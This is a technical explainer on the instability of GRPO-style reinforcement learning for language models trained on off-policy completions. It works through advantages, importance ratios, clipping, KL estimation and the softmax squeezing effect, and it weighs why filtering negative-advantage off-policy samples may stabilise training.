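# Filtering negative-advantage off-policy samples when fine-tuning language models with policy gradients

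## Learning from rewards with completions from another policy

Reinforcement learning is now a standard late stage of training large language models. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a program or a second model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In some runs, the score rises for a while, then falls and stays down, and the output turns into gibberish. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B for many updates on answers that an older copy of it had written, and saw accuracy climb quickly and then collapse.

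Failed answers that the model being trained would not have written itself may make training unstable. Training lowers their probability even when it is already tiny, and the lost probability shifts to other answers. An easy remedy is to leave such answers out of the update. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported that this stabilized some otherwise unstable training runs.

### From logits to a policy update

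A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The model is a policy in the sense that it gives a probability to each possible next token. The policy in training is usually written π_θ, where θ is the model's weights. A completion is one full response to a prompt, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

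The simplest way to train a policy on rewards is REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. For each token y_t of a completion, with s_t standing for the prompt and all the text before that token, it changes the weights by

Δθ = α · A · ∇_θ log π_θ(y_t | s_t)

Moving the weights along the gradient ∇_θ log π_θ makes the token more likely, and the learning rate α sets the size of the step. A is the advantage, the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward. The update makes a completion's tokens more likely if its reward is above the baseline, where A is positive, and less likely if its reward is below the baseline, where A is negative.

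The baseline is meant to reduce noise in the updates. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that it does not bias them because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over tokens sampled from the current policy, and so does any fixed multiple of it. If a different policy wrote the text, the average is generally not zero, and subtracting a positive baseline consistently pushes the current policy away from what the other policy tends to write.

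### The group advantage

PPO (proximal policy optimization), for years the standard algorithm for this kind of training, gets its baseline from an additional network that predicts the reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without that network. It samples a group of completions for the same prompt and compares each one with the rest:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

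Suppose a mathematics problem has 12 completions, the group size used in *F-TIS* (Blagoev, Ersoy and colleagues, 2026). A completion earns 1 if its format and final answer are both right, and 0 otherwise. If 3 of the 12 succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages of the nine failures have the same total magnitude as those of the three successes.

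The numbers vary considerably with prompt difficulty. They also depend on whether the software divides by the standard deviation, which DeepSeek-V3.2 does not do.

| Correct out of 12 | Success, GRPO | Failure, GRPO | Success, mean only | Failure, mean only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.32 | −0.30 | +0.92 | −0.08 |
| 3 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 11 | +0.30 | −3.32 | +0.08 | −0.92 |

The only failure on an easy prompt therefore gets a much more negative advantage than each of nine failures on a difficult prompt. Both formulas give the advantage the same sign. If all 12 completions succeed, or all 12 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

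GRPO gives every token in a completion the same advantage. If a failed solution has nine correct lines and one with an arithmetic error, the update lowers the probability of all ten. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) describes this as an attribution problem, because a negative advantage discourages even the correct early steps, and a positive advantage reinforces any faulty steps in a completion that succeeded by luck.

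### Correcting for the wrong author

Generating completions is slow because the model produces tokens one after another. Engineers therefore like to use each batch for several updates or generate completions on other machines. Either way, the current policy π_θ comes to differ from the behaviour policy μ that generated the completions, so the data are off-policy.

Importance sampling is the textbook correction. An average over samples from μ becomes an average over samples from π_θ if each sample carries a weight equal to its probability under π_θ divided by its probability under μ. For a single token this importance ratio is

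ρ_t = π_θ(y_t | s_t) / μ(y_t | s_t)

If the behaviour policy gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the current policy gives it 0.05, the importance ratio is 0.25. With exact importance weights, the baseline term again averages to zero in the expected gradient.

The exact weight for a whole completion is the product of its token ratios, so small deviations compound over thousands of tokens. In an example from the blog post *a geometric view of off-policy sequence masking* (2026), each ratio is off by 0.1%, and the product over 2,000 tokens reaches about 7.4. PPO and GRPO instead weight each token by its own ratio, which is more stable but only a partial correction, because it ignores how likely the current policy was to produce the preceding text. Tian and colleagues consider this omission important.

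Both algorithms also limit how far a single batch can move the policy. For each token they maximize

min( ρ_t · A , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. With the common setting ε = 0.2 the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The effect of the formula is to remove a token's gradient once its ratio has moved past the bound in the direction of the update. A token in a successful completion gets no further encouragement above 1.2, and a token in a failed one no further discouragement below 0.8. Clipping only withholds a push. It does nothing to bring back a token whose probability has already moved too far.

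Clipping also throws away data. When Tian and colleagues kept the usual clipping range while reusing very old completions, clipping excluded more and more tokens from the updates, and accuracy levelled off early. The run that collapsed had a much wider range, from 0 to 5.

### Measuring the distance between two policies

The importance ratio compares two policies on one token. KL divergence compares two whole distributions:

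KL(μ ‖ π_θ) = Σ_i μ_i · log(μ_i / π_θ,i)

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. For example, if μ gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and π_θ gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then KL(μ ‖ π_θ) is about 0.51 and KL(π_θ ‖ μ) is about 0.37.

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary at every position, and training software rarely stores that much. It usually keeps only the log-probability of each token that the behaviour policy actually drew. That is enough for an estimate, since, as Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, sets out, the divergence is just the average log-ratio over samples from the first distribution. For a completion of T tokens the estimate is

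(1/T) · Σ_t log( μ(y_t | s_t) / π_θ(y_t | s_t) )

A token whose probability fell from 0.20 to 0.05 contributes log 4, or about 1.39, while a token that has become more likely contributes a negative amount. One completion can therefore give a negative estimate even though the true divergence is never negative, so the estimate is best treated as a noisy measurement. It also matters which policy generated the tokens. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that a related estimator is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the distribution it assumes. A plain average over completions from μ can estimate KL(μ ‖ π_θ), but not KL(π_θ ‖ μ).

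The original GRPO has another KL term, which compares a different pair of models. It penalizes the policy for moving away from a frozen copy from before training. Many groups working on mathematical reasoning, including Blagoev and colleagues, omit this penalty.

### Where off-policy completions come from

Tian and colleagues remark that ordinary GRPO is almost never strictly on-policy. The most common reason is that the software generates a large batch, splits it into smaller ones and makes an update on each. The first update uses fresh data, but the policy has changed by the last one. Staleness is the number of updates made to the policy since the data were generated. Four updates per batch is typical, and Tian and colleagues tried up to 1,024. Making more updates per batch is appealing because it reduces the number of generation phases. In a run of 4,096 updates, going from four updates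 per batch to 1,024 reduces the generation phases from 1,024 to four.

Asynchronous generation has a similar effect. The machines that write completions receive new weights only occasionally, so they use an older copy of the policy. Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues (2025) studied this arrangement in *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* and found that it matched or beat on-policy GRPO. In one configuration, they refreshed the copy every ten updates. They also proved a lower bound on the improvement in reward, but the bound is useful only while the old policy stays close to the new one and the rewards for a prompt vary.

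Completions can also be off-policy because of training-inference mismatch. Most systems generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. The two programs differ in numerical precision and low-level arithmetic code, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. A completion can therefore be off-policy as soon as it is generated. *A geometric view of off-policy sequence masking* shows that the importance ratio is the product of a factor for the mismatch and a factor for staleness. Suppose the generating program gave a token a probability of 0.20, the training program gave it 0.19 with the same weights, and later updates lowered that to 0.05. The mismatch factor is 0.95 and the staleness factor is about 0.26, so their product is the 0.25 from before.

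Completions may also come from a different model. Blagoev and colleagues consider people with unequal hardware who want to train on the same task and share the work of generating completions. They paired a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a 3-billion-parameter one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and let each learn from the other's answers as if they were its own. Both ended up performing well below the level they reached alone. The two policies already differ at the first update, so generating completions with more recent weights would not remove the mismatch.

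The last source of off-policy data is a different prompt. A developer may add a hint to get some correct answers to a hard problem, then remove it before the update so that the model learns to solve the problem without it. Even if the weights are identical, a step that was likely with the hint may be very unlikely without it. The ratio reflects this difference only if the software computes the behaviour policy's probability with the hint and the current policy's without it. If it uses the same prompt for both, the data will look on-policy when they are not.

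### Two kinds of collapsed text

Collapse means a lasting fall in reward, with output that becomes random, repetitive or malformed. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of collapse by the entropy of the next-token probabilities, −Σ p_i log p_i. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when a few tokens have nearly all of it.

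In high-entropy collapse, the text drifts into unrelated material, as in the invented example "the total is 14 harbour violet unless the seventh". A similar but milder problem occurs in otherwise healthy models. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a random Tibetan token in the middle of coherent reasoning about a drawing puzzle, where any of the three most likely tokens would have made sense. Such episodes do not count as collapse because they are brief and the model recovers. They do suggest that failed completions may not be the only cause of gibberish. According to the report, gibberish is likely to reinforce itself because some of the completions that contain it earn a reward.

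In low-entropy collapse, the model becomes very confident in a narrow set of outputs. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) shows how a model's rewrites of one sentence, about the beer brand Guinness and ending in "Cheers to that!", changed during training. At step 500, the model rewrote the sentence fluently. By step 2,500, it was producing phrases like "high-five to that", and at step 3,000 the output was almost entirely "high-five high-five high-five". This example illustrates what the repetition looks like, but it is not evidence that off-policy failures cause it.

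The two forms can look the same on a graph of reward alone, but they differ in entropy. A remedy for one may not help with the other.

### The filter and the reasoning behind it

The divergence filter drops a completion from the update when its advantage is negative and its estimated KL divergence from the current policy exceeds a threshold.

The filter keeps successful completions however far they are from the current policy. Blagoev and colleagues argue that a success gives the policy something to move towards, even if another model wrote it, whereas an off-policy failure does not. In their account, making that failure less likely ends up raising the probability of improbable tokens, which often produces gibberish. DeepSeek-V3.2 offers a slightly different intuition, that a model learns most from its own mistakes and can be misled by mistakes far from anything it would write.

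Neither explanation is a proof, and YSS and colleagues dispute the premise that distance is the quantity to monitor. In their experiments, training still collapsed when tighter clipping removed more of the divergent tokens in failed completions.

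## What lowering one token's probability does to the others

When a single update lowers the probability of an unlikely token in a fixed context, the softmax function determines how the other tokens' probabilities change. Usually the most likely token gains probability and the other unlikely tokens become even less likely. This is the opposite of the effect described by Blagoev and colleagues, who say that penalizing a failed completion from another model ends up making improbable tokens more likely.

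### One small step on the logits

Consider one position in a completion. The current policy gives the possible next tokens probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, and the completion contains token s, the sampled token. A policy-gradient step moves the logits in the direction that increases A · log p_s. Differentiating the softmax formula gives the slope of log p_s for each logit:

∂ log p_s / ∂z_s = 1 − p_s

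∂ log p_s / ∂z_k = −p_k, for every other token k

A step of size η changes each logit by ηA times its slope. If A = −1, the sampled token's logit falls by η(1 − p_s), and the logit of every other token k rises by ηp_k.

It would be natural to conclude that every other token gains probability. But a probability depends on how a logit compares with the rest. For small changes,

Δp_i = p_i · (Δz_i − Σ_k p_k Δz_k)

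The sum is the average change in the logits, weighted by probability, so a token gains only if its logit rises by more than this average. Here the average is ηA(p_s − C), where C = Σ_k p_k² is the sum of the squared probabilities. Substituting it gives the formula that YSS and colleagues derive for any token i other than the sampled one:

Δp_i = ηA · p_i · (C − p_s − p_i)

The sampled token's probability changes by ηA · p_s · (1 + C − 2p_s), which always has the same sign as A. Both formulas leave out terms of order η².

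C measures how concentrated the distribution is. It equals the chance that two independent draws produce the same token, so it is 0.01 for a hundred equally likely tokens and close to 1 when one token has nearly all the probability.

The derivation assumes that training changes the logits directly. This is accurate for a model in which only the last layer learns. In a full language model, the same weights produce the logits in every context, so an update in one context also changes the logits in others.

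### A five-token example

Suppose there are five possible tokens with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005. Then C is about 0.537. The table shows how each probability changes when A = −1.

| Token's probability | Training penalizes the 0.015 token | Training penalizes the 0.70 token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | +0.1248η | −0.0957η |
| 0.20 | −0.0643η | +0.0727η |
| 0.08 | −0.0353η | +0.0195η |
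| 0.015 | −0.0226η | +0.0027η |
| 0.005 | −0.0026η | +0.0008η |

When training penalizes the 0.015 token, only the 0.70 token gains probability. Another token would gain only if its probability plus 0.015 exceeded 0.537. Even the rarest token loses probability, although its logit rises slightly. The penalized token loses 0.0226η and the top token gains 0.1248η, so more than four fifths of the gain comes from tokens that the update did not penalize. The full softmax formula with η = 0.1 shows the same pattern, giving new probabilities of about 0.712, 0.194, 0.077, 0.013 and 0.0047.

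Penalizing the 0.70 token has the effect that Blagoev and colleagues describe. Every other token gains, including the rarest.

With a positive advantage, every sign in the table flips. Rewarding the 0.015 token therefore also raises the probabilities of the 0.20, 0.08 and 0.005 tokens, and lowers that of the 0.70 token. This complicates the usual defence of the divergence filter, because the filter keeps even very unlikely completions if they succeed.

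### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) named the pattern in the middle column the squeezing effect. It proves that, in a softmax classifier where only the last layer learns, the penalized option always loses probability and the most likely of the remaining options always gains. What happens to the rest depends on the starting distribution. If all the options are equally likely, the others share the lost probability equally. If one dominates, it usually takes probability from all the others as well.

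Ren and Sutherland also say that squeezing tends to get worse as the penalized token becomes less likely. The five-token example only partly supports this. Penalizing the 0.20 token raises the top token by 0.254η, about twice as much as penalizing the 0.015 token does, but most of that gain comes from the penalized token, which loses 0.227η. When the 0.015 token is penalized, the top token gains 5.5 times what the penalized token loses, and the rest of the gain comes from the other three tokens.

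The evidence that this happens in language models comes mainly from direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The data are usually off-policy, because other models or people wrote both responses. Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of response, including paraphrases and unrelated sentences. Nearly all of these log-probabilities fell, eventually including those of the preferred responses. The exception was the sequence made by taking the model's most likely token at each position, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses had raised their log-probability only from −130 to −90.

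If squeezing is worst for unlikely responses, making the rejected responses more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland did this by first fine-tuning on both responses in each pair. The probabilities of other responses then fell more slowly during DPO. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat the standard model's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. Before DPO, they had won slightly less than half with either judge. The extra fine-tuning also exposed the model to more text, so the result only suggests that reduced squeezing caused the improvement.

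*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) intervenes more directly, by weakening the penalty on a rejected response once the geometric mean of its token probabilities falls to around 0.10 or below. In experiments on Pythia-410M, a small open model, standard DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 11.9 and that of unrelated ones by 27.6, while the most likely sequence gained 5.9. With the weakened penalty, preferred responses gained 1.2 and unrelated ones lost only 1.4. Some of this improvement may come from the upward push on preferred responses, which the change also keeps strong for longer.

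Reinforcement learning also trains on successful completions, which concentrate the distribution in a different way. In *Beyond the Sampled Token*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tracked the probabilities of the most likely token, the second most likely and so on during GRPO training. As training went on, the sampled token was more often the policy's most likely one. Training on failures alone slowed this concentration but did not stop it, as one would expect if some penalties spread probability out and others concentrate it.

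The squeezing effect explains repetition better than it explains gibberish. A policy that puts more and more probability on its top choice is likely to repeat the same phrases and less likely to draw a random word from the tail of the distribution.

### Peaks, valleys and entropy

YSS and colleagues call a sampled token a peak if its probability is at least C and a valley if its probability is below C. The most likely token is always a peak. In the five-token example it is the only peak, but a flatter distribution can have several. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, C is 0.26 and the first two tokens are peaks.

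The effect of a penalty on the other tokens depends on whether the penalized token is a peak or a valley. Penalizing a peak raises the probability of every other token, because p_s is already at least C. Penalizing a valley lowers the probability of every token that is less likely than C − p_s. In a concentrated distribution, this usually includes every token except the most likely one.

YSS and colleagues carry the calculation through to entropy, H. To first order, the change is

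ΔH = −ηA · [ p_s log p_s − Σ_k p_k² log p_k + H · (p_s − C) ]

For a valley, the bracket is never positive. With the distribution held fixed, the bracket is a convex function of p_s, so between p_s = 0 and p_s = C it cannot rise above the straight line joining its values at those two points. At p_s = 0 it equals the covariance between a token's probability and its negative log-probability, which cannot be positive because one falls as the other rises. At p_s = C it equals −C times a KL divergence, which cannot be positive because a KL divergence is never negative. The bracket is therefore at or below zero everywhere from 0 to C. A separate argument shows that the bracket is never negative for the most likely token.

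This gives a prediction for each combination of advantage and token class:

| | Peak (likely token) | Valley (unlikely token) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Entropy usually falls | Entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | Entropy usually rises | Entropy falls |

Penalizing a peak can lower entropy if the peak is not the most likely token. YSS and colleagues give the example of probabilities 0.46, 0.40 and 0.14. C is about 0.391, so the 0.40 token is a peak, but penalizing it lowers entropy very slightly. They consider such cases rare. In the five-token example, penalizing the 0.015 token lowers entropy by 0.257η, and penalizing the 0.70 token raises it by 0.148η.

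Penalizing unlikely tokens should lead towards one kind of collapse, confident repetition, and penalizing likely tokens towards the other, random text. YSS and colleagues tested this by training on one class at a time, and entropy changed in the predicted directions.

Penalizing a token raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities. This lowers the policy's entropy when the failed token is one of the less likely ones, but flattens the distribution when it is the policy's top choice. Some descriptions of squeezing overlook this difference. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, concludes from the same rule that negative feedback drives the policy towards low entropy.

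### Why unlikely tokens get the largest push

The sampled token's logit moves by η(1 − p_s) for an advantage of 1 or −1. The factor 1 − p_s is 0.985 for the 0.015 token and 0.30 for the 0.70 token. A token whose probability is already close to 1 produces almost no update.

When the current policy generates the completions, sampling rare tokens less often compensates for this. A token with probability p appears in a fraction p of the samples, so its expected push is proportional to p(1 − p), as *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. This product is about 0.015 for the 0.015 token and 0.21 for the 0.70 token.

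Off-policy data can remove this compensation. Suppose the behaviour policy gives the 0.015 token a probability of 0.30. The token is then sampled twenty times as often, so without any correction its expected push is twenty times as large. Multiplying by the importance ratio, 0.015 / 0.30 = 0.05, would cancel this increase exactly. Ordinary clipping would give a negative-advantage token with a ratio that low no push. The full push therefore appears only when a training run omits both corrections, as Blagoev and colleagues did in their first experiment with two models.

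Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that the size of a token's gradient at every layer also lies between two multiples of (1 − p_s), provided that no layer stretches or shrinks its inputs without limit. They then took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learning logic puzzles with GRPO, sorted the sampled tokens into four groups by probability, and updated the model on one group at a time. Updating on only the tokens with probabilities below 0.25 reproduced most of the pattern of the full update. It also changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than updating on those tokens directly did.

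An update should raise the probability of tokens in successful completions, but the side effects were so large that slightly fewer than half of such tokens with probabilities above 0.75 rose. Yang and colleagues improved a 3-billion-parameter model's results on the puzzles by 35.9% over plain GRPO by giving unlikely tokens less weight, and by 38.5% by updating on them in a separate pass before the likely ones. The experiments included both successful and failed completions, so they show that unlikely tokens dominate updates but not that unlikely tokens from failed completions do particular harm.

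They also used nearly on-policy data, with two updates per batch. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that likely tokens dominate instead as the data become more off-policy. Its calculation includes the importance ratio ρ and clipping, so a token's push is (1 − p_s) · ρ · A, or zero if the token is clipped. Importance ratios vary most for unlikely tokens, with a variance roughly proportional to (1 − p_s)². Clipping therefore removes unlikely tokens more often as training moves away from the behaviour policy. In measurements on Qwen2.5-7B, unlikely tokens produced much larger gradients than likely ones at first, but likely tokens produced the larger gradients as the data became more off-policy.

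When the data are very stale, clipping reduces the effect that unlikely tokens would otherwise have on the update, so most of the update comes from likely tokens.

Training-inference mismatch can also be greatest for unlikely tokens. In *Taming the Tail*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) model the mismatch as an error of at most ε in each logit, and show that this changes a token's log-probability by at most 2ε(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. They also find that when an unlikely token is sampled, the generating program has tended to overestimate its probability. The tokens that get the largest push may therefore also have the least reliable importance ratios.

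### What the common explanation still needs

Blagoev and colleagues may be right that training on off-policy failures leads to gibberish, but the squeezing effect works against the mechanism they propose. The looser explanation in *DeepSeek-V3.2* avoids this problem because it does not specify which tokens gain probability.

The common explanation doesn't fully explain how penalizing failures leads to gibberish. One possibility is that the harmful updates fall on likely tokens. A completion can be very improbable as a whole even though most of its tokens are easy to predict. Suppose another model answers an English mathematics problem in French. The current policy may assign a tiny probability to the first French word, but after several French words it will assign a fairly high probability to the next one. If the answer is wrong, training penalizes all of these words. Penalizing the predictable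 ones raises the probability of every alternative at those positions, including nonsense tokens.

Text the model didn't write seems to consist mostly of peaks. Wang and colleagues fed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the reference solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems. The actual next token was the model's top choice, which is always a peak, 83.8% of the time. These solutions were correct, and failed ones might be less predictable, but most of their tokens probably aren't valleys.

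Results from search agents, models that look up information before answering, also hint at this. In *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), the agents' language broke down while entropy rose, the probabilities of sampled tokens fell, and negative advantages persistently outweighed positive ones. The paper's hypothesis is that this imbalance gradually flattened the distribution, which fits the algebra if the penalties fell mainly on likely tokens.

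By itself, though, this would mostly damage text that follows openings the current policy rarely writes. The policy's English answers would degrade only if the damage spread to other contexts. Even so, when Tian and colleagues masked different parts of failed completions, they traced collapse to tokens that follow an unlikely prefix.

Damage can spread from one context to another because they share parameters. Ren and Sutherland express the effect of one training example on another as a product of three terms: the push from the training example, the response of the softmax function in the second context, and the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly the two contexts are linked through the weights. In their example of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, training on images of a 4 also raises the probability it assigns to 4 when given a 9. In their DPO experiments,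 paraphrases of rejected responses lost probability faster than paraphrases of preferred ones, although neither appeared in the training data.

With shared parameters, penalizing an unlikely token could have exactly the effect that Blagoev and colleagues describe. In the five-token example, suppose that the 0.015 and 0.70 tokens swap probabilities in a second context, and that a third of each logit change in the first context carries over to the second. Penalizing the 0.015 token in the first context then also penalizes the most likely token in the second, where all the other tokens gain probability. The rarest gains about 0.0011η, compared with 0.0008η if training had penalized the most likely token there directly. The indirect penalty is stronger because the size of the push on the token's logit comes from the first context, where it is 0.985 instead of 0.30.

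The figure of a third is invented, and we cannot work out from the algebra how closely two real contexts are linked. Yang and colleagues found that training on unlikely tokens greatly changed the probabilities of likely ones, which suggests that such links are strong. But they did not examine whether this raises the probability of nonsense tokens in particular.

The remaining possibility is that the effects accumulate over many steps. The formulas describe a single small update, which slightly changes the probabilities, C and the classes of the tokens. A training run makes hundreds or thousands of updates, and with stale data it may keep penalizing the same failed completion long after the current policy has stopped producing anything like it.

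## Why negative updates on fixed data do not stop by themselves

When a model trains on its own fresh completions, each penalty for a failure makes that failure less likely, so later batches contain it less often and the penalties usually soon become rare. A fixed dataset still contains the failure however improbable it has become, and every pass over the data lowers its probability again.

### A penalty that fades and one that does not

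Suppose a prompt has only two possible completions, one right and one wrong, and training only penalizes the wrong one. Let p be the wrong completion's probability under the current policy, and let z = log(p / (1 − p)) be the only number that training adjusts. With an advantage of −1 and a learning rate of η, an update on the wrong completion lowers z by η(1 − p).

If the current policy generates the data, the average update is ηp(1 − p), the same form as for a single token, and it vanishes as p falls. If a behaviour policy wrote the data and half of them are wrong, the average update is 0.5η(1 − p). This approaches 0.5η and stays there. Starting from p = 0.5 with η = 0.1, the probability of the wrong completion falls as follows:

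| Average updates | Fresh completions | Fixed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 5 × 10⁻²² |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 2 × 10⁻²¹⁷ |

The model had practically stopped giving the wrong answer long before the thousandth update, but training keeps changing z at full speed. Almost none of the later movement in the last column improves the model.

Training can still collapse on fresh data. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Even with only one GRPO update per batch, the reward rose at first and then collapsed within 800 steps. Training on stale failures is therefore at most one of several causes of collapse.

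### An objective with no upper bound

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain the problem by asking what REINFORCE maximizes when a behaviour policy μ supplies the data and nothing corrects for it. If successes earn +1 and failures −1, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_successes μ(y) log π(y) − Σ_failures μ(y) log π(y)

where y is a whole completion. Log-probabilities are never positive, so the first sum cannot exceed zero. The second part has no such limit, because −log π(y) grows without bound as π(y) approaches zero. If μ(y) is 0.25, each halving of π(y) adds 0.25 × log 2, or about 0.17, to the objective. The gain is the same whether the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25 or from 10⁻²⁰ to half of that, although only the first change has any noticeable effect on the expected reward. Le Roux and colleagues conclude that training drives the logits towards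 minus infinity and eventually ruins the model.

They also rewrite the loss, which is minus the objective, in terms of KL divergences. With a baseline b, it is

L(π) = constant + R⁺ · KL(μ⁺ ‖ π) − R⁻ · KL(μ⁻ ‖ π) − b · KL(μ ‖ π)

μ⁺ is the behaviour policy restricted to completions with positive rewards and weighted by those rewards, and R⁺ is the total weight before normalization. R⁻ and μ⁻ are defined in the same way for negative rewards. Minimizing the loss pulls the current policy towards the successes and pushes it away from the failures. The last term pushes the current policy away from the behaviour policy's likely completions if b is positive, and pulls it towards them if b is negative. A KL divergence has no upper bound, so a term that pushes the policy away can keep lowering the loss without limit.

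With rewards of 0 and 1, as in much training on math problems, no reward is negative, so R⁻ is zero and the push comes entirely from the baseline b. If b is the mean reward, it equals R⁺, so the pull and the push have equal weights at any success rate. For example, if a quarter of the completions succeed, R⁺ and b are both 0.25.

The last term also explains why a baseline is harmless on-policy. When π equals μ, the divergence between them is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) checked the direction of the off-policy push in a simulation with stale data and no importance ratios. In at least 99.5% of steps, shifting all the advantages up pulled the policy back towards the older policy, and shifting them down pushed it away.

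A low enough baseline removes the problem. According to Le Roux and colleagues, the baseline must in general be as low as the lowest reward to guarantee a bounded objective. If there are only two possible rewards and the baseline equals the lower one, every failure has an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from failures.

### Letting the weight on failures fall to zero

TOPR, the algorithm that Le Roux and colleagues propose, keeps the failures but gives them less weight as the current policy moves away from them. Its expected gradient is

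Σ_successes μ(y) · r(y) · ∇log π(y) + Σ_failures μ(y) · min(1, π(y)/μ(y)) · r(y) · ∇log π(y)

A success always has a weight of 1. A failure also has a weight of 1 until it becomes less likely than it was under the behaviour policy. After that, its weight is the importance ratio of the whole completion. In the two-completion example, the average update on the wrong completion becomes ηp(1 − p), the same as with fresh data.

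Several familiar methods differ only in the weights they use:

| Method | Weight on a success | Weight on a failure | Objective bounded above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE without correction | 1 | 1 | No |
| Training on successes only | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Importance sampling | π/μ | π/μ | Yes |
| Truncated importance sampling | π/μ, at most 1 | π/μ, at most 1 | Yes |
| TOPR | 1 | π/μ, at most 1 | Yes |

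Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective is bounded above if the weight on failures can fall to zero. If the weight has any positive minimum and some rewards are negative, the objective is unbounded. A minimum weight of 0.01 would slow the descent by a factor of up to a hundred but never stop it. TOPR does not reduce the weight on successes in the same way, because the policy would then be slow to learn good completions to which it currently assigns low probability.

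The ratio for a whole completion shrinks quickly because it equals exp(−T · D), where T is the number of tokens and D is the average of log(μ/π) over them, the simple KL estimate that a divergence filter can use. For a completion of 1,000 tokens with D = 0.01, the weight is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, so TOPR practically drops a long failed completion after a small drift. The divergence filter also reduces the weight to zero, but all at once when the divergence crosses a threshold.

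Penalizing distance from the original policy μ can also stop a failure's probability from falling. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* (Sakhi, Arzhantsev et al., 2026) analyses an objective that subtracts (β/2) · (log π(y)/μ(y))² from A · log π(y). As the failure becomes less likely, the squared term eventually grows faster than the gain from lowering its probability further. With A = −1 and β = 0.5, the probability stops falling at about 12–14% of its original value, if the normalizing constant in the paper's solution is between 0 and 1. As in the KL decomposition, shifting the baseline changes which policy is optimal.

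### When the policy improves anyway

An unbounded objective does not always produce a bad policy. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak et al., 2025) studies the same uncorrected update, called AsymRE, and determines which policy it leads to for each baseline. The critical value of the baseline is V_μ, the expected reward of the behaviour policy.

If b is below V_μ, the current policy converges to

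π*(y) = max(0, μ(y)(r(y) − b) − τ) / (V_μ − b)

where the constant τ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The limit does not depend on the starting policy, and its expected reward is at least V_μ. The same holds for each round if training repeatedly generates new data from the limit policy and starts again with the same baseline. If b equals V_μ, all the probability ends up on the completions with the largest value of μ(y)(r(y) − b), which usually means a single one. If b is above V_μ, the limit depends on the starting policy and can be worse than the behaviour policy.

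Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, give an example that is small enough to work through. Three possible answers have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the behaviour policy gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so V_μ is 0.58. They consider only a baseline of 0.58. The theorem supplies the other two rows:

| Baseline | Limiting probabilities | Expected reward |
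|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0, 0.87, 0.13 | 0.83 |
| 0.58 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | Depend on the starting policy | As low as 0 |

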